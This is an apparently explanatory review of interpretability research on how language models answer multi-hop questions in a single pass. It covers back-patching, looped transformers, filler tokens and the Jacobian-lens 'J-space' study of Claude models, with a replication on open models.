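Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata and tested six models. They first removed questions a model could answer by a shortcut. For example, they dropped "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" if the model also answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is" or "The spouse of the performer is". They then compared questions the model answered correctly with questions it got wrong despite answering each hop correctly when asked separately.

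They read the internal states with Patchscopes, which copies a state into a second prompt and lets the model continue. The second prompt describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, then ends with a placeholder. If the state from "Imagine" replaces the placeholder and the model then describes John Lennon, the state contained the bridge entity. Patchscopes can find entities in early layers that the logit lens misses.

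These are the average layers at which each entity first became readable, in the cases where it did:

| Model (number of layers) | Bridge at end of first hop, right answers | Bridge at end of first hop, wrong answers | Answer at last token, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
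| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

The bridge appeared before the answer in every model, as the depth account predicts. Biran and colleagues also looked for information passing from the end of the first hop to the last token, partly by blocking attention between those two positions. They detected it in 71% to 97% of cases, mostly in the middle layers.

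The evidence that a late bridge causes failures is weaker. When models got the two-hop question wrong, the bridge appeared later on average in four of them but slightly earlier in the other two. Patchscopes also found the bridge in only 41% to 78% of cases, so the averages leave out many questions.

### Back-patching

If the second lookup fails because it starts too late, feeding a late state back into an earlier layer should help. Biran and colleagues tested this with a method that they call back-patching:

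1. Run the question and save the state at one position in a late layer, such as layer 20.
2. Run the same question again, replacing the state at that position in an earlier layer, such as layer 6, with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual.

The saved state now passes a second time through the layers in between and can use any facts stored there. At least one back-patch produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and position. In Llama 3 8B, the share was 39% at the end of the first hop and 47% at the last token. Since the models could answer each hop separately, this suggests many failures come from the order of the layers, not from missing facts.

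Back-patching is useful for diagnosis, but Biran and colleagues say it is not a practical way to run a model, and they expect chain of thought to work far better. They counted a question as rescued if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, and only someone who already has the answer can tell which of them succeeded. Biran and colleagues did not find a way to choose the layers in advance. With so many attempts, some successes may also be luck.

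### Answers that become readable before the bridge

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, challenge the idea that models resolve the hops in order. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with two, three or four hops, and found that the final answer sometimes became readable in an earlier layer than the first bridge entity. These are the results for questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly:

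| Hops | Average layer, first bridge at the subject | Average layer, answer at the last token | Questions where the answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37.2% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 69.8% |

The last column covers only questions for which both entities were readable. Liu and colleagues' statement that they saw no inversion for two-hop questions is true only of the averages. The answer came first in more than a third of the individual cases.

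They propose that models recall facts broadly and then extract the relevant one. In this account, MLP layers in the lower part of the model recall many facts that fit the context, at several token positions. Some of these may belong to later hops. Attention in higher layers then selects the answer. Liu and colleagues express the probability of the right answer as a sum over routes:

P(answer) ≈ P(hop-by-hop route) × P(every hop succeeds) + P(direct route) × P(answer by direct route) + other routes

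Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model takes the hop-by-hop route with probability 0.7 and the direct route with probability 0.3. The two hops succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, and the direct route gives the right answer 20% of the time. The hop-by-hop route then contributes about 0.50 to the probability of a correct answer, and the direct route contributes 0.06. With more hops, the hop-by-hop contribution shrinks because every hop has to succeed, so the direct route accounts for a larger share of correct answers.

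The evidence for early recall has weaknesses. In GPT-J, the final answer did not appear before the first bridge on average for any number of hops. Patchscopes is also noisy in early layers, where it often produces common names, such as those of countries. If questions with more hops more often have common names as answers, noise alone could produce some of the inversion. When Liu and colleagues filtered out the outputs least similar to the question, the average inversion in four-hop questions remained, but with one filter it was only 0.2 layers.

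An answer that is readable early might not affect the output. To test this, Liu and colleagues corrupted individual states in an otherwise clean run. In GPT-J, corrupting early states at the last few tokens did more damage than corrupting those at the subject, and the damage increased with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, the same corruption did much less damage than corrupting the subject states. So the clearest inversion and the strongest effect on the output come from different models. Corrupting the last few tokens may also disrupt how the model processes the question in general.

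### What would separate the two accounts

Biran and colleagues think back-patching gives the second lookup access to earlier layers, while Liu and colleagues think it strengthens early recall of the answer. Back-patching would improve results under either explanation, so an improvement doesn't show which one is right.

The order in which entities become readable is more informative. If a model always computes the answer from the bridge, the answer can't be available first. So if the answer really is available before the bridge on a correctly answered question, the model had some other route to it, though it may also have used the hop-by-hop route.

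Removing the first fact is another test. A strictly sequential model should then fail, while a model with a direct route may still succeed. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions after researchers had removed the first fact. Replacing the bridge with another entity tests the opposite prediction, because the answer should change to match if the model uses the bridge. (Researchers have since done this in Claude models.)

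The two accounts can both be true of ordinary two-hop questions, because a model could work through some in order and answer others from a direct association between the song and the mother. Biran and colleagues also filtered out questions that a model could answer without the first relation, which should have removed many direct associations from their sample.

### Two facts learned separately

Ordinary training text may mention "Superstition" and Stevie Wonder's mother on the same page, so a correct answer doesn't prove that a model combined two facts. Made-up facts avoid this problem, as with the invented biographies. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), among others, found that models often struggle to combine facts they have stored.

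Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. The training data also included 273,600 two-hop combinations, all drawn from 95% of the facts. The other 5% appeared only as single facts.

The model eventually answered new combinations perfectly when both facts came from the larger group. It also improved when only the first fact came from the smaller group. But when the second fact came from the smaller group, its accuracy stayed near chance no matter how long training lasted.

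Zhang and colleagues explain this by what each layer learns. In a two-hop question, the bridge entity is already readable at layer 5, so later layers have to perform the second lookup. But when the model trains on a single fact, the lower layers find the answer by layer 5. The upper layers only have to convert that answer into an output, so they never learn to look up the fact.

To test this, they fitted a linear function that predicts the last layer's state from the layer-5 state. It was almost exact for single facts but much less accurate for two-hop questions, as expected if the upper layers do more computation on two-hop questions. They then trained only the upper layers on the single facts from the smaller group, using internal states as inputs instead of tokens. Two-hop accuracy improved substantially, even though this training included no two-hop questions.

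### The identity bridge

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, used a different kind of extra training. Without it, their models, which saw single facts but no two-hop questions, failed to combine the facts. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because nothing in the training data requires the model to treat an entity it outputs as the same entity when it appears in the input.

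They therefore added examples in which the model receives a bridge entity and has to repeat it, such as "Stevie Wonder" followed by "Stevie Wonder". In the simplest setting, with one possible first relation, accuracy on two-hop questions rose to nearly 100%, but it fell steadily as they increased the number of first relations to nine. GPT-2-style models and models with more recent designs showed the same pattern.

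Lin and colleagues explain the success with a one-layer model in which each input token gives every possible output a score, and the model adds the scores. With invented numbers, the "Superstition" question might look like this:

| Input | Score for Stevie Wonder | Score for Lula | Score for another mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Superstition" | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| "singer of" | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "mother of" | 0 | 6 | 6 |
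| Total | 5 | 7 | 6 |

The model gives the right answer only because "Superstition" by itself makes Lula a slightly more likely answer. Lin and colleagues prove that training with the repetition examples produces such a preference in the simplest setting. Roughly, the model learns to associate Stevie Wonder with both himself and Lula. Training favours solutions that reuse patterns, so when the model learns to associate the song with Stevie Wonder, it also learns to associate the song with Lula. Without the repetition examples, the song makes no mother more likely than any other, and the model fails.

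So the model never looks up the singer and then his mother. Lin and colleagues call the model's method a shortcut, which explains why accuracy falls when there are more relations. If questions can also ask for the mother of the song's producer, a direct link from the song would favour both mothers, and adding up the scores can't distinguish the singer's mother from the producer's.

They also fine-tuned pretrained language models on real single facts. When a model newly learned to answer a two-hop question, the answer also became more likely in a prompt that left out the first relation, such as one asking for a novel's birthplace instead of its author's. This suggests that the shortcut contributes to pretrained models' answers too. Stronger weight decay or smaller starting weights improved accuracy when there were many relations, and brought the model's state after the first hop closer to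 its state for the bridge entity. This is some evidence of a two-step method, although similar states do not prove that the model uses them in sequence.

### Why looping the layers can help

A looped transformer runs the same layers more than once, feeding the output of one pass into the next. If layers 1 to 4 hold the fact about Stevie Wonder's mother, the second pass can look it up after the first has found Stevie Wonder, so the model needs only one copy of each fact. Back-patching does something similar manually for one hidden state, but a looped model can learn to use the second pass during training.

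Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers of their model share weights with the bottom four. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact came from the smaller group, and to 84% when both did. In a Llama-style model, these figures were 83% and 54%. On sentences about real entities from Wikidata, they ranged from 62% to 79%.

Sharing weights also changed how the model represented the bridge entity. In the standard model, the state for the bridge after the first hop was unrelated to the state that the same entity produces in layer 1 when it appears in the prompt (cosine similarity of about 0). In the looped model the similarity was 0.81, so the second pass receives the bridge in a form that its layers can already handle.

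Looping alone isn't always enough. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, created two separate worlds, each with 500 entities and 5,000 facts. The training data contained every fact from both worlds, but two-hop sentences about only the first. When tested on two-hop questions about the second world, a looped transformer, a standard eight-layer transformer and an earlier looped design called DiscoLoop never answered more than 1.2% correctly.

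One likely reason for the different result is the number of two-hop examples. Zhang and Chen trained on two per fact in the first world, while Zhang and colleagues used 7.2 per fact in their larger group of facts. Other researchers whose looped models succeeded also used about seven or more. When Zhang and Chen doubled their number to four, the model still failed.

They then designed a family of looped models called Baton. After the first pass, the model converts its prediction of the bridge back into a token embedding, the same vector it would receive if the bridge were in the prompt. The second pass reads this embedding. When training scored only the final answer of each sentence, the best version reached 99% accuracy and stayed there. When the first pass handed over an ordinary internal state instead, accuracy was at most 3%, even though that pass still found the right bridge at least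 99.9% of the time. The second lookup therefore depended on how the bridge was represented.

Language models normally train to predict every token, not just answers. Trained that way, the same version peaked at an average of 78% and ended at 49%. At the end, it could still state all the single facts from the second world and usually found the bridge. The failure was in the second lookup, and Zhang and Chen do not know exactly why it developed. Their models are small and use a single sentence pattern, so large looped models trained on ordinary text may behave differently.

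### When both facts are in the prompt

If the prompt contains both facts, a model doesn't need to retrieve either from its weights, but it still has to use one to find the other. It can attend to both from any layer, so storage in the wrong layer can't explain a failure.

In part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025), Allen-Zhu tested this on models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt gives three people's birth years, then lists three more people, each of whom shares a birth year with someone in the first group. The question is when one person in the second group was born. Choosing among the three stated years at random would be correct 33.3% of the time.

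The 8-billion-parameter transformers, trained on one trillion tokens, scored about 50%. All the other models scored within 5 percentage points of guessing, including models that replace ordinary attention with more efficient mechanisms. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of the larger transformers' advantage. Changing the wording or asking about other attributes did not help.

The models were nearly perfect when a prompt stated the requested birth year directly, so they could find a single fact. They struggled to follow the link from one person to another. But Allen-Zhu tested them before any fine-tuning and after training on one trillion tokens, about a fifteenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 8B. The result shows that this skill develops slowly in ordinary pretraining, not that 8-billion-parameter models can't learn it. Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple two-hop examples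 to the training data early on.

### Chain of thought and filler tokens

Chain of thought avoids the depth bottleneck because the model writes out the bridge. Once it has written "Stevie Wonder", every layer can help look up his mother. The model also reads the name as a token embedding, as in ordinary training text, which is the form the Baton models needed. Liu and colleagues offer a compatible explanation, that the written name makes the model more likely to recall the right answer.

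Filler tokens are tokens with no useful content, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer. The model runs all its layers at each dot, so it has more positions where it can retrieve facts and store intermediate results. But a layer-20 state at a dot, like one at any other position, can depend only on lower layers. Dots in the prompt therefore add room for parallel work without allowing a longer sequence of steps.

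Brauer and colleagues measured how much filler helps large models that have to answer immediately. Their two-hop questions ask, for example, for the last letter of the name of the capital of Haryana, a state in India. They also cite a result by Greenblatt for Gemini 3 Pro on three-hop questions:

| Model | Questions | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | Two hops, last step a letter | 61% | 70% |
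| Kimi K2 | Two hops, last step a letter | 69% | 75% |
| Qwen 3 480B | Two hops, last step a letter | 43% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Three hops | 18% | 34% |

Large models can therefore answer many two-hop questions without writing out intermediate steps, though three hops were much harder for Gemini 3 Pro. The letter questions only partly test combining two facts, because the second step is closer to spelling than to recalling a fact, and some final letters are easy to guess. Newer models may do better.

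Filler made of dots, counting or the alphabet gave similar gains, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help, as expected if the model uses the extra positions to work on the question. When filler was present, the last position in DeepSeek V3 attended less to the question and more to the filler, and the filler positions attended to the question.

To test whether the model uses the states at the filler tokens, Brauer and colleagues transplanted those states between questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" The two questions in each pair added the same number to different facts. With 100 dots as filler, the answer to the question that supplied the states rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible outputs. The model switched completely to that answer in 13% of cases, so only part of the computation happens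 at the filler tokens.

They also used the logit lens to read intermediate results at the filler positions, and asked another language model to interpret the resulting lists of tokens. This recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases. On questions that required adding two retrieved numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number appeared at the early filler dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 got such a question wrong, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had retrieved both facts but failed to combine them.

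## A small set of shared representations in Claude models

To answer a two-hop question in one pass, a model has to represent the bridge entity in a form that later layers can use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) argues that Claude models have a common format for such intermediate results. It consists of directions in the residual stream, each of which makes the model more likely to say a particular word. Many later computations can use a concept in this format, even if the model never says the word.

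Researchers at Anthropic published the study in July 2026. They mainly tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated some experiments on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. They took the idea of a shared "workspace" from a theory of human consciousness, but take no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens assumes that every layer represents a word in the same way. The Jacobian lens instead translates an earlier state into the terms of the final layer before reading it as tokens. To find the translation, Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to the state h at layer ℓ and position t affects the final state at that position and at every later position t′:

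J_ℓ = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t)

The term in brackets is a Jacobian, a table that gives the effect of each number in the earlier state on each number in the final state. Averaging over 1,000 prompts produces one matrix per layer. The lens multiplies a state by this matrix and then converts the result into a ranked list of tokens:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J_ℓ h))

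W is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the rescaling the model normally applies before W. If J_ℓ leaves every state unchanged, the formula gives the logit lens.

Averaging across prompts separates a state's general effect on the model's output from its effect in one context. In an invented example, adding a direction to the state raises the logit of "spider" by 2 on each of two prompts, but raises the logit of "8" by 3 on one and lowers it by 3 on the other. The average effect is 2 for "spider" and 0 for "8", so the lens associates this direction with "spider".

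On a two-hop question whose intermediate answer is Mars and whose final answer is "red", the Jacobian lens's top-ranked token changes from "color" to "Mars" to "red" as the layers go up. The logit lens also finds "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but gives meaningless fragments in lower layers. The tuned lens, which is trained to predict the model's output from each layer, ranks "red" first from early on and doesn't show the intermediate steps.

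The Jacobian lens is the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token. But on two-hop questions, removing its direction for the bridge entity changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction from either other lens, and this test is more relevant for finding intermediate steps.

The average covers all later positions, but a few pairs of positions may dominate it. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that the largest effects were those of a position on itself and those involving a few particular positions. The lens may therefore reveal more about what the model is about to output than about what it could output much later. Gurnee and colleagues got similar results when they counted only effects on the current position, so their main findings don't seem to depend on effects on later ones.

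### The J-space

The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction, called a J-lens vector. There are more of these vectors than the residual stream has dimensions, so sums of them can typically produce any state at all. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the states that a few of them can produce:

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ, with no negative a and k usually no more than 25

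They can then split any state into a J-space part, which is the nearest such sum, and a remainder.

With layers numbered from 0 to 100 by depth, the lens gives mostly noise below about layer 38 and the next token above about layer 92. The J-space acts as a workspace only between these layers.

One experiment tested this lower boundary without the lens. The researchers completed sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a mixture of two countries' token vectors. In the early layers, the internal state reflected the mixture roughly in proportion. From about layer 38, it was close to the state for one country or the other, and switched sharply between them as the mixture changed. So the model's processing does change at this depth, although the experiment doesn't show that the J-space causes the change.

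### Swapping the bridge entity

Replacing the bridge entity tests whether a model uses it to reach the answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and "spider" appears in the lens in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors the state contained and exchanged the two amounts:

new state = old state + (b − a) × v_spider + (a − b) × v_ant

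If the state contains a = 5 units of "spider" and b = 1 unit of "ant" (invented numbers), the swap removes four units of "spider", adds four of "ant", and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. With the swap applied at every position, the model answered "6".

The method also works across languages. Asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answers with the Chinese word for "big", but the English words "big" and "bigger" also appear in the lens. Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".

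Across 50 two-hop questions, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the matching answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The other trials may have failed because the model answers some questions by a direct route, or because the J-lens vector captures some concepts poorly.

The "spider" vector might also have contained some of the answer "8", so the swap could have changed the answer directly. To check this, the researchers compared swapping the bridge with swapping the answer over different ranges of layers. The bridge swap took effect about 17 percent earlier, which is good evidence that the model uses the bridge to compute the answer.

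They then tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the state. For each bridge entity, they averaged the model's states over prompts that implied it in different ways, and subtracted the average for all the bridge entities. The J-space part of the resulting vector typically contained only 10–15% of its variance. They swapped each part separately, and did the same in a simpler task where the model thinks of an item, such as a sport, and then names it:

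| What the swap exchanged | Two-hop answer changed to match | New item among the top five outputs |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% | 88% |
| J-space part | 61% | 59% |
| Remainder | 28% | 5% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 6% | 0% |

When they swapped only the remainder, later layers could still write the new concept into the J-space. Holding the J-space fixed prevented this, and most of the effect disappeared, but the original concept also stayed there and continued to favour the original answer. The last row therefore shows that the J-space has the stronger effect when the two parts conflict, not that the remainder has no influence of its own.

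### One concept, several questions

A shared format should let different computations use the same representation. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. Unlike function vectors, which change the operation a model performs, this swap changes what the operation is applied to.

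The full test had four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), with four questions per category and 12 swaps per question. The swap produced the matching answer in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries, 34 of 96 for months and animals combined, and none of 48 for number words. The evidence for a format that many computations can use is strong for countries but patchy elsewhere.

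Swaps worked best for concepts whose J-lens vectors were strongly present before the swap, and number words had the weakest presence. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them inside it in a form that doesn't match the vectors for single number tokens. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Following a calculation through the layers

Numbers appear in the lens during a multi-step calculation. Opus 4.5 correctly completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, which requires 4 + 17 = 21 and then 21 × 2 = 42. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 are all absent through roughly the first third of the layers, then rise in rank together until they separate around layer 71. The number 21 reaches first place, 42 follows about eight layers later, and 49 comes first only in the last few layers. Gurnee and colleagues report that activation patching gave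 the same order.

The model therefore seems to compute the sum in sequence, though its answer was already gaining rank before 21 reached the top. The lens shows intermediate results but not how the model gets them, so it can't show whether Opus 4.5 adds 4 and 17 by rotation or by combining a rough size with a last digit.

A model can also calculate in this way while it writes something else. Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, and it copied the sentence correctly. The lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" at successively higher layers on a token in the middle of "crookedly".

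### What works without the J-space

Much of what a model does seems not to depend on these representations. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in various languages and swapped the name of the language in the J-space, at the tokens of the question. These are the results for a Spanish passage when they swapped "Spanish" for "French":

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
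| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (it does) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the language's name appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task. So a concept can be present in the J-space without affecting the output. The experiment has a weakness: the swap did not cover the passage itself, so the model could still use the original text to continue it.

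An experiment on line lengths avoids this problem because its swaps covered every position. When the model continued a passage whose lines were roughly equal in length, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for a line's length, numbers appeared, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer from "46" to "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the same swap changed "F" to "S".

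The swap had no effect on the line breaks, but this is little evidence about how the model uses the count, because the J-space held no count to change. It is more informative that the model broke the lines correctly without putting the count in the J-space. The model must hold the count in some other form and move it into the J-space when a question requires it. Gurnee and colleagues have not found the mechanism that moves it.

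The researchers describe tasks that don't need the J-space as automatic and tasks that do as flexible, but they can't reliably predict which tasks need it. Naming a concept and avoiding it can differ in this respect. For example, one sentence mentions croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. Removing the "France" vector from layers 38 to 54 hardly affected the model's ability to name the country. But when the model had to name a different country, the same intervention made it about five times as likely to name the implied one by mistake, on average over 63 such items.

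### Removing the J-space

To test a wider range of abilities, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position across a range of layers. They kept the directions for any word among the ten most likely outputs, because removing those could simply have stopped the model from saying its answer. They compared the altered model's results on 14 tasks with those of the intact Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

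Even the strongest ablation hardly affected scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU or on tasks such as picking the odd one out, finding an answer in a text, judging sentiment, and judging whether a sentence is acceptable English. But scores on ciphers, analogies, summaries, trivia questions, two-hop questions, translation and sonnets fell well below those of Haiku 4.5. Accuracy on two-hop questions dropped to near zero under the strongest ablation.

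On GSM8K word problems, the model kept much more of its performance when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. Written steps stay in the text, where the model can reread them, so the J-space doesn't have to hold them.

This pattern fits the distinction between automatic and flexible tasks, but answer format may explain some of it. All the unaffected tasks let the model choose from a few options or copy from a text, while most of the affected tasks require it to produce something new.

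The results for simple facts are also mixed. Anthropic's summary of the study lists recalling them among the things that don't involve the J-space. The MMLU results support this, but MMLU questions are multiple-choice. The ablation did considerable damage on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that doesn't supply possible answers. The swap from France to China also changed the answers to one-step questions. This doesn't show that such questions require the J-space, because a swap supplies a wrong country, while an ablation leaves the rest of the model's representation of France in place.

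### How much the J-space holds

Gurnee and colleagues measured capacity in several ways, and the results answer different questions.

Researchers counted the active J-lens vectors in a state by reconstructing it from more and more of them, until adding another improved the reconstruction no more than adding a random direction would. In the workspace layers, the median count was about 25. Several vectors can reflect related concepts, so this doesn't mean the state held 25 separate ideas. For example, after the single word "shark", the lens showed "whale", "fish", "swimming" and "ocean".

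Together, the active vectors explained less than 10% of the variance in the model's states, beyond what random directions explained. The J-space part is therefore small, but it may still be important. The lens favours directions with large and consistent effects, and *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) proves that such a direction may explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance.

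To find out how many separate items fit in the J-space, the researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and checked the lens at each comma. They counted a word as present if it ranked in the top 25 at any workspace layer. When the words were unrelated, about six of those read so far were present at a time, and only one or two at a single layer. When the words came from one category, nearly all 80 were present once the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet read. The J-space was apparently representing the category, and the model replaced that category within a few words when the list moved to a new one.

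Some kinds of content also compete for space. In one experiment, the model had to think about two things while it copied a sentence. When both were concepts and one was in the lens, the other was there 46% of the time, close to the 53% expected by chance. But a concept and the result of a calculation appeared together only 9% of the time, compared with 29% expected by chance. The calculated answer appeared somewhere in the response in 95% of trials when the model had only the calculation to think about, and in 72% when it also had to think about a concept.

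All these limits apply to a single position in the text. Attention can retrieve information from earlier positions, so a model that holds only a few unrelated words at one comma can still access the rest of the list.

### How the model spreads these representations

A shared representation is useful only if many parts of the model respond to it. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into MLP layers and measured the size of the output relative to that for random directions. For J-lens vectors, this ratio rose from about 1 in the early layers to roughly 10 in the workspace layers, while it stayed near 1 for the output directions of individual neurons in the previous layer.

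The tenfold figure may partly reflect how the lens works. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* shows that averaging Jacobians favours directions that grow as they pass through the layers, and MLP layers are likely to amplify these directions. The test also fed each direction to the MLP on its own, although real states contain many at once.

Attention heads can carry the same content to later positions. The researchers looked for heads that amplify J-lens vectors and copy each one without turning it into another, then removed the top 1% of heads in the workspace layers. In the layers where this had the most effect, 67% of the words in the lens's top 25 remained, compared with 86% when they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers. The most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

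Removing these heads hurt performance much more on a task that depends on moving J-space content between positions. The researchers added a J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", while the model read the prompt, then asked it what thought they had implanted. The model named the right concept 54% of the time with all its heads, but only 9% without the selected ones. Removing random heads did no harm. This is better evidence of broadcast than the MLP result because it shows the effect of stopping the transmission.

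### Concepts with no single token

The lens can display only concepts that a single token can express. It shows "prompt injection" as two separate words, and "blackmail" only as the fragment "black". It also does not show how concepts relate to each other. For example, a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show that the spider has eight legs.

Gurnee and colleagues tried to extend the method to about 12,700 common words of any length. For each word, they collected passages where it should come next, averaged the model's states just before the word, and subtracted the average for the other words. They then adjusted the result for how states normally vary. When they swapped the resulting vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven, the model gave the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer as German instead of Russian. Swapping the J-lens vectors for the first tokens of the two names did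 not change the answer.

The new vectors worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while J-lens vectors became much less effective for longer words. So some failed swaps probably reflect the limits of the lens, and the J-space as defined only approximates whatever the model uses. But like the tuned lens, the new method sometimes finds the final answer too early and misses the steps in between.

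### Testing the claims on an open model

Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on Claude because Anthropic doesn't publish its weights. Anthropic did release code for the lens and the test prompts, and it invited comments from experts. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the study was still changing in May and June of that year, partly in response to their questions. Such comments can improve the experiments and their interpretation, but they can't replace an independent check of the measurements.

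Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, provide a partial check. In September 2026, they reran the experiments on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 64 layers. They also tested two looped transformers, Ouro-2.6B and Huginn-0125. Their results, next to those for Claude, were:

| Experiment | Claude | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn-0125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped item among the top five outputs | 88% | 69% | 80% | 98% |
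| Two-hop answer follows the swap | 54–70% | 52% | 29% | 6% |
| One concept swapped across several questions | 40% | 42% | 38% | 13% |
| Model names an implanted concept | Most trials | Never | 31% | Never |

The swap results for Qwen are close to those for Claude, even though Qwen answered only 63% of the two-hop questions correctly before any swap. The main findings are therefore unlikely to depend on something peculiar to Claude or to Anthropic's measurements. Removing the vector for the concept in a question left 72% of Qwen's correct answers intact. Removing ten J-lens directions left 64% intact, compared with 97% for ten random token directions. Like Claude, Qwen can often answer without the J-space representation, even though replacing it can change the answer.

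Qwen never named an implanted concept, so that finding may not hold for standard transformers in general. Its capacity also looked much smaller, at 0.7 words from a list. Wang and Reid compare this with "~25" for Claude, but that figure counts active vectors, and Claude's figure of about six unrelated words is closer to what they measured. They attribute Qwen's low number to the lens rather than its memory, because another way of reading the same states raised the number to 2.0.

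They also argue that the lens can't detect a concept the model holds in mind but isn't using to produce the next token. This seems too strong. The lens averages effects over later tokens and many other prompts, so a concept can appear without influencing the current output. In Claude, "nine" and "seven" appeared while the model was copying a sentence about a painting. Qwen's score for holding a concept in mind was 0.38 when instructed to focus on it and 0.07 otherwise.

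### When the layers run more than once

In a looped model, a later loop can undo a change researchers make in an earlier one. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times and was trained to produce a usable output at the end of every loop. On a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the lens showed "boots" and "shoe" in the first loop and "Italy" in the second.

Wang and Reid found that swapping a concept in Ouro worked best when they repeated the swap in every remaining loop. Swapping in loops 2 to 4 gave the matching answer in 38% of trials, compared with 21% for loop 2 alone. When the swap in loop 2 alone failed, the new answer typically rose to 7th place by the end of that loop, then fell to 44th by the end of loop 4, while the original answer returned to first. The later loops apparently recomputed the original concept from the prompt.

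Likewise, removing one concept's direction in loop 2 changed none of Ouro's correct answers, but removing ten left only 14% of them intact. Later loops can therefore restore a single missing concept but not most of the J-space, so an experiment that removes one direction may understate how much the model depends on it.

Huginn-0125 runs a core of four layers 16 times in this study and receives the encoded prompt again at every repetition. A concept that it finds by the second or third repetition stays readable through all 16 because the model computes it again each time rather than storing it. When Wang and Reid stopped supplying the prompt after half the repetitions, the answer's rank fell from about 11th to 2,749th within one repetition. When they supplied a different prompt instead, the model switched to that prompt's answer in all 30 tests.

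Huginn's low two-hop score is weak evidence against a shared format, because it answered only 28% of those questions correctly without any swap. The two looped models also differ from each other and from Qwen in size and training, so the comparison can't show which differences come from looping. Of the three models, only Ouro could name implanted concepts. Wang and Reid suggest that this is because its training rewarded a usable output after every loop, but with only one model of each kind, this is still a guess.

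## Reasoning skills present before reasoning training

Writing out intermediate steps gives a model more chances to retrieve and use what its weights hold. Many developers therefore further train a base model, which has had only pretraining, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Researchers call the result a thinking model. Thinking models check their own work and try other approaches when one fails, and they score much higher on mathematics than their base models. The extra training may have taught them new skills or when to use skills they already had.

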